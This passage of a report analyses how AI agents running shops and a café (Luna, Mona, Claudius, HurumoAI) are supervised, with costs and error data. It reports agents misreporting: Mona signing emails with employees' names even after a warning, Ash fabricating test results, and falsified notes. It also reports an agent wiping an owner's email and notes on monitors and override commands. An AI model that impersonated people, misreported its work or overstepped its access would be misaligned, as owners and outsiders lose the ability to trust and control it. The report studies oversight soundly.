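The less accurate open-weight model catches more bad decisions than the leading model, but it loses the shop money because it refuses a quarter of the good deals. An unusual checker that can refuse deals is worth having only if it is also competent. The open-weight model might still be useful if it could only flag decisions for someone else to review.

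Other measurements of error correlation vary too much for an owner to rely safely on any one of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the overlap comes from the events themselves, because a surprising result makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, finds an error correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averages 0.90.

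An owner could measure how often a supervisor makes the same mistakes as the worker by giving the worker and several possible supervisors the same few hundred past requests, including some known to have been handled wrongly. Anthropic could have done this with Claudius's early discounts before choosing a model for Cash.

### Independent records, and a decision before the discussion

A supervisor that reads the records itself avoids the m + f = 1 problem. If Cash could search the original conversation with a customer, it could tell real promises from invented ones, whichever model it ran on. The supervisor needs records that the worker can't write, such as the payment system's list of transactions or the supplier's invoice, because a worker's own notes can be false, as Vendo's were about the conference supplies.

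The Village's argument over the logs suggests that the order of work also matters. A supervisor that examines the evidence and writes down its decision before reading the worker's case can refer back to that decision later. Xu and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told the model to settle on its own answer first, compare the group's claims with it, and justify any change. With this instruction, GPT-4o abandoned 17 percent of its right answers when facing the group with roles, down from 56 percent. The supervisor in the example above would then miss 34 percent of bad decisions instead of 65 percent, and its value would recover to about $0.33 a request. Another instruction, which told the model to look for signs of manipulation in the conversation, was somewhat less effective, with GPT-4o abandoning 25 percent of its right answers.

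Too much suspicion is also a problem. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false claims, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 99.5 to 18.2 percent. But when the other agents were correct, it got wrong 38.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of good advice to the training cut this to 1.1 percent, and the model still resisted most false claims. A shop that tells its supervisor to be strict should check how many good deals the supervisor refuses.

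### Procedures, limits and human approval

A supervising agent can miss mistakes because it checks the work only superficially, even when checking is its whole job. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this in some of the seven multi-agent systems they studied in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They sorted the failures in 1,642 runs into 14 types. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2 percent of the failures, and incorrect checks made up 9.1 percent. Most of the failures started elsewhere, but a good check at the end might have caught some of those too.

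Researchers also tried to improve ChatDev, a system in which agents play the parts of a software company. On a test of 32 tasks, one set of changes raised the number it completed from 8 to 11 (25.0 to 34.4 percent), and another raised it to 13 (40.6 percent). With so few tasks, the gain could be partly luck, and even the better version failed more often than it succeeded.

A fixed procedure doesn't rely on the checker to think of the right question, which is probably why Anthropic's rule about looking up costs worked better than its CEO agent. But an agent can skip a procedure, or report that it followed one when it didn't. Software can prevent both by blocking a quote until it has a record of a cost lookup for that item, though it will catch only the mistakes that its list of questions covers.

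Simple rules can catch some common mistakes so well that even a good supervising agent becomes redundant. The Journal's shop, for example, had no checkout rule against selling below cost, though such a rule is almost free to run. Suppose that 60 of the worker's 100 bad decisions in the earlier example are sales below cost, and that the rule also blocks nine good clearance sales. The rule saves $600 and loses $27, for a gain of $573, compared with $465 from the careful supervisor. If the shop then adds that supervisor to review the remaining requests, it stops 32 of the other 40 bad decisions and saves $320, but its wrong refusals and running costs also come to about $320.

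The limit has to cover every way money leaves the shop, including refunds, and it has to be enforced outside the model. *Agents of Chaos* explains that a language model receives instructions and ordinary messages as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably verify who has authority over it. One agent in the experiment still rejected more than 14 variations on a fake command that claimed to switch off its safety settings. But Ash could wipe its owner's email system because it had the access, and an account with fewer permissions would have prevented the damage regardless of what anyone told Ash.

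Human approval is the most flexible check and usually the most expensive. If a person takes two minutes over each request and earns $30 an hour, c is $1. In the example, the worker's mistakes cost the shop an average of $1 a request, so even a person who caught every mistake would save nothing overall. But if a bad order costs $200 and the worker gets one in ten wrong, a person who catches nine out of ten of those mistakes saves an average of $18 per order for a $1 check. This is a reason to send people only the expensive or unusual decisions. They also need to see the original records, because a person who reads only the agent's summary can miss the same mistakes as a supervising agent.

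The approval should work through the payment system, so that nothing happens until a person presses a button. That is how a human stopped the sale of $5 MacBooks. Sending a correction in the chat gives a person less control, and Kozobarich warns that agents can treat human input as one more message to interpret, misremember or outvote. The owner also needs a way to prove their identity that doesn't depend on the accounts the agents use every day, and has to set it up before anything goes wrong. Andy couldn't have arranged this with Doug and Mira after he was locked out of his Discord account.

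## Have later AI-run businesses made money with their agent teams?

By the latest published accounts, neither of the businesses that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 has made a profit. Luna, an agent built on Claude, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco store that sells books, candles, games and art prints. Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café, which serves coffee and sandwiches in Stockholm. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company as saying it moved on from vending machines because they had become too easy for the newest models.

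It is less clear whether either business has an agent team. HurumoAI, a start-up that a journalist founded in 2025, did have one, since all its executives and employees were agents.

### How many agents run the store and the café?

Lichtenberg writes that a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO" in each of Andon Labs' operations, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. He doesn't quote Petersson on this or name any of the sub-agents. Fortune says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and an editor checked the facts.

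Andon Labs' own posts describe one agent in each place. The store's launch post says the company signed a lease and gave it to "an AI". The café's launch post, according to lukaspetersson's *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, says the company gave the lease to "an AI named Mona". Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) also describes a single agent, which acts as the store's chief executive.

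Luna gave its own account in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the store opened. It lists the bank account, purchasing, inventory, email, scheduling and hiring among the things it controls itself. The only other agent it mentions is Wren, which handles the phone. Luna told a reporter for Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* that it writes Wren's briefings, but that it can't see every detail of the system it runs on, so there may be agents it doesn't know about. The team Andon Labs has documented therefore consists of one general agent and one specialist for phone calls.

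Luna's supervisors are people. It calls them "the Board" and says it refers major decisions to them, such as a change in store hours or a large purchase. Leah Stamm of Andon Labs approves some of the spending. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) also describes a guardrail system that compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. If the system uses a language model, it is the closest thing to a supervising agent in either business. It probably wouldn't flag an order for too many candles, because that would be a bad decision but probably not a broken rule.

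If Lichtenberg is right, Andon Labs has published nothing about how the sub-agents share the work or what they add. If the other accounts are right, the two businesses are more like the first phase of Project Vend than the second, but with more human help.

### Was Luna ever profitable?

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 to open the store and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. In April, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) and Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) reported that Luna was making a profit. Figures in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) and in Observer show a loss, as do those in *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which the German trade site etailment published five months after the opening.

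| Date in 2026 | Source | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Pena | Axel Backlund says that Luna "is making a profit" |
| 23 April | Good Morning America | About $15,000 spent on stock, $2,000 in sales |
| 29 April | Business Today | "Reportedly profitable", with no figures |
| Late April or May | Observer | Not profitable; Luna estimates monthly costs of about $14,300 and sales of $6,000 to $8,000 |
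| 15 September | etailment | Just over $60,000 of the budget left, about $20,000 in sales, about $20,000 in AI costs |

Backlund's remark came a day before the figures of $15,000 and $2,000, so the store can't have gone from a profit to a loss in between. He may have meant that Luna was selling goods for more than they cost. Business Today gives no source for its claim. No report with figures shows a profit at any date.

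Sales of about $20,000 in five months, or $4,000 a month, also fell short of the $6,000 to $8,000 a month that Luna had expected. In its post after 13 days, Luna wrote that revenue was growing but conceded that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper would bring people in only once. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that most of the money would come from AI-obsessed tourists buying a mug or a T-shirt.

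The store has probably lost more than the $40,000 missing from its budget. If Luna's sales went back into the same account, Luna spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent for that time comes to $37,500, and Luna had already spent about $15,000 on stock by late April. The remaining $7,500 is far too little to cover the contractors who fitted out the store and the wages of two full-time workers. Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills with other money, possibly including its AI bill from Anthropic.

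Andon Labs can afford these losses more easily than an ordinary shopkeeper could. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, the company makes its money mainly by testing new models for AI developers before their release. SFist reports that its founders said from the start that they didn't expect the store to be lucrative. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store's lead worker, Felix Johnson, says "we're not pushing sales." A human owner who needed the income might have changed the stock, raised more money or closed by the summer.

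### The café's good fortnight

Mona opened the café on 18 April with a budget of a little over $21,000. Two articles published three days apart in mid-May disagreed about how it was doing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) based its headline on sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in the first two weeks. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) thought that Mona was driving the café out of business, because it had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink.

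Mona made 27 percent of the first two weeks' revenue from two deals. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 codes, each redeemable for a cup, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The deals show some commercial skill, but a café can't count on making such sales every two weeks.

The spending was also less reckless than it looked. The Associated Press, which first reported the figures, says that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS reports that Mona's first task list included the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If Mona paid the deposit from the budget, it accounts for most of the $16,000, and the café may eventually get it back.

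In November 2026, Tuutti reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. In its first two weeks, the café took in about $333 a day, or $242 without the two special deals. To reach even $242 with fewer than 10 sales, customers would have to spend more than $24 each on average. Most people spend less than that on coffee and a pastry, so sales have almost certainly fallen a long way.

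### Tokens and rent

Over five months, Luna's AI costs and its sales each averaged about $130 a day. Mona operates in another country and uses another company's model, and on many days its AI also costs about as much as its customers spend. Neither business can make a profit like this, even with free premises, because sales also have to pay for the goods.

Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s. At 35 percent, the goods behind $20,000 of sales cost about $13,000. The store's position after five months is then roughly as follows, with wages, utilities and unsold stock left out:

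| Andon Market, about five months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $20,000 |
| Cost of the goods sold (assuming a 35 percent margin) | −$13,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| AI | −$20,000 |
| Result before wages and other costs | −$50,500 |

The store would still have lost $30,500 before wages if the AI had been free, or $13,000 if the rent had been free. To cover both the AI and the rent at the same margin, it would need sales of about $33,000 a month, eight times its actual sales.

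No arrangement of agents could have changed the rent, because Andon Labs chose the premises and committed to three years, or $270,000, before Luna bought any stock. The café's location is also a handicap, and an agent can't move it to a busier street. An agent could order a bigger sign, though. Business Today describes a visitor who walked past the entrance twice because the sign was so easy to miss.

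The AI bill does depend on how the agents are organized. In both businesses it is a fixed cost, like rent, because the agents work whether or not customers come in. Mona wakes about every 30 minutes to read its messages and review its tasks, or up to 48 times a day, while its café makes fewer than 10 sales a day. Luna told Sherwood News that it spends its nights reconciling deliveries, analyzing sales and drafting social media posts. Its store was open 56 hours a week in the spring, a third of the week. If the AI bill is spread evenly over the week, running Luna only during opening hours would have saved about $13,000 in five months. The saving would be smaller if Luna had to do its night work during the day.

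Adding agents would raise the bill. Even at three times the tokens, the low end of Anthropic's estimate for teams, Luna's bill for the five months would have been $60,000. The team would have had to add $40,000 in profit on goods to pay for itself, and the store earned about $7,000. Teams are more likely to be profitable in a business with high sales per decision. At Andon Market, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, by its own count, on about $130 of sales.

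### Mistakes in the records

A second agent might still be worth paying for if it prevented expensive mistakes. Both businesses made many mistakes, and the published reports often record who noticed them.

Some of the mistakes were visible in records that Luna already had. It forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and got one of the workers to come in at the last minute, SFist reports. Later that month it made another scheduling error, and the store closed for three days, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). A second agent assigned to compare the opening hours with the staff schedule would probably have caught both errors, but a few lines of software could do the same. A supervising agent that relied on Luna's messages might not have understood how serious the closure was, since Luna wrote several messages playing it down, as Backlund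 told Pena.

Other mistakes of this kind involved prices and stock. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, etailment reports, and a web search would have exposed the difference. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. An agent that could see the reason for the order would not have listed them. But the mistake would have been more likely if one agent had bought the covers and another had listed the stock, because the second might have seen only a delivery of 1,000 items.

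It is harder to judge whether a second agent would have prevented the excess candles. By 23 April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock. At a 35 percent margin, that is more than the cost of everything the store sold in five months. In April, a second agent would have seen $2,000 of sales and a full stockroom. It might have advised Luna to stop buying, or it might just as easily have agreed that a new shop needs full shelves. Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna can do each task by itself but may lack a "strategic element", and a second copy of the model would probably lack it too.

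Mona twice wrote to Swedish officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently because it expected the officials to take a person more seriously. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, it promised to stop after a warning but soon did it again under a different colleague's name. An agent that checked outgoing emails for false signatures could easily have caught the second email.

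Mona also signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. It chose the supplier because the company didn't ask for BankID, the digital identification that most Swedish services require and Mona doesn't have. A second agent could have insisted on other quotes, but it would have lacked BankID too, so a person with BankID could have helped more.

### What the agents forgot

Mona placed 10 orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves for a café with a handful of workers. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the agent's limited context window was probably the cause, since Mona no longer takes an old order into account once it drops out of the window.

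A second agent given the same window would see an ordinary order for napkins but not the nine before it. To catch the mistake, it would need its own list of past orders, ideally from the supplier's invoices. But Mona could check that list itself before ordering, as Claudius learned to do with costs. If an extra agent cost $30 a day, an invented figure, it would also have to prevent a loss like the $106 in delivery fees every three or four days to cover its cost.

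Luna's memory failed in a similar way with an employee who was often late. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did nothing for months, until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. It then recommended "parting ways", and the company's staff reviewed and carried out the decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the humans more or less led Luna to the decision. A human manager with the policy at hand would probably have acted much sooner.

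Forgetting doesn't explain everything. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna told the employee not to stress and recorded the delay as "no issue." etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning. A second agent trained to be just as accommodating might well have agreed with Luna, as Seymour Cash did when Claudius asked for leniency toward customers. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says more ruthless models did better financially in the company's tests, but he worries about what they would do to employees.

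These lapses cost the store little. With sales of about $130 a day and an average of eight opening hours, 91 minutes of opening time is worth about $25 in sales, or $9 in profit on the goods. The three-day closure cost about $400 in sales and $140 in profit. A flawless supervisor for the staff schedule would have helped customers, but the profit it saved would have covered only a small amount of its token use. The same lapses would cost a busy shop far more.

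### What people in the room noticed

Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the baristas explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of the 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. A second agent with a list of the kitchen's equipment could have questioned the egg order, but it could also have suggested the oven, as Mona did after learning that there was no stove.

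The staff knew more than any agent because they worked in the kitchen. They put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". But they usually found out about an order only when it arrived. Mona also missed deadlines with its main wholesaler five times, and a barista had to come in on his day off for a 5 a.m. emergency delivery. Asking a barista to confirm each large order in Slack would take a minute and use knowledge that Andon Labs already pays for.

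Mona also applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch it had generated without ever seeing the street. The police sent it back. Willison objects that suppliers and officials never agreed to take part in the experiment, and he wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. That rule would have caught the sketch and the emails in other people's names, but it might not have caught the eggs, which mostly inconvenienced the café.

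Leah Stamm needed no special knowledge to help Luna. Luna kept reordering bottled water without asking whether the store needed it, and by its own account Stamm told it to think the matter through. Luna then canceled the order and offered free tap water. Another agent could have asked whether the store needed the water if its instructions had told it to challenge repeat orders. Stamm also told Luna to stop deferring decisions, advice that an agent told to check everything would be less likely to give.

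The one documented division of labor caused a mistake. Wren told customers that the store would call them back, although Luna can't make outgoing calls. Luna admitted to Sherwood News, whose reporter was still waiting for his call, that it had not mentioned this limit when it briefed Wren. A single agent that answered the phone and knew its own tools might not have made that promise.

### HurumoAI, a company staffed by agents

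HurumoAI had no shop, so it did not have to pay for rent or stock. Evan Ratliff, a journalist, described the company in Wired in November 2025. All of its staff were AI agents, including the chief executive, Kyle Law, the technology chief, Ash Roy, and the head of marketing, Megan Flores. Ratliff set them up with a commercial service for building agents. They could send emails and Slack messages and make phone calls, and each had a document as its memory.

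The organization chart didn't make the agents' reports reliable. Ash once phoned Ratliff to say that user testing had finished and the app's performance on phones was up 40 percent, but nobody had tested anything and there was no development team. A chief executive who learned about the product from Ash had the same unreliable source as Ratliff. Made-up claims like these also went into the agents' memory documents, and the agents later treated them as facts.

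The agents did very little unless something prompted them, and then they had trouble stopping. When they chatted in Slack about their invented weekends outdoors, Ratliff joked that it sounded like a company offsite. They started planning one, exchanged more than 150 messages and used up the $30 of credit he had bought. That was much less than Luna's bill, but it paid for no work. Kyle took part in the discussion, and his title gave him no way to end it.

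Ratliff got better results by limiting the agents' meetings. A computer science student helped him write a program that set the topic, the participants and the number of times each could speak. The company eventually produced a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time on the internet for the user and sends back a summary. Ratliff's account covers only the first months and reports no profit, which is normal for a start-up with a prototype. He didn't try building the same app with one agent and the same software, so it is unknown whether adding agents with other job titles helped.
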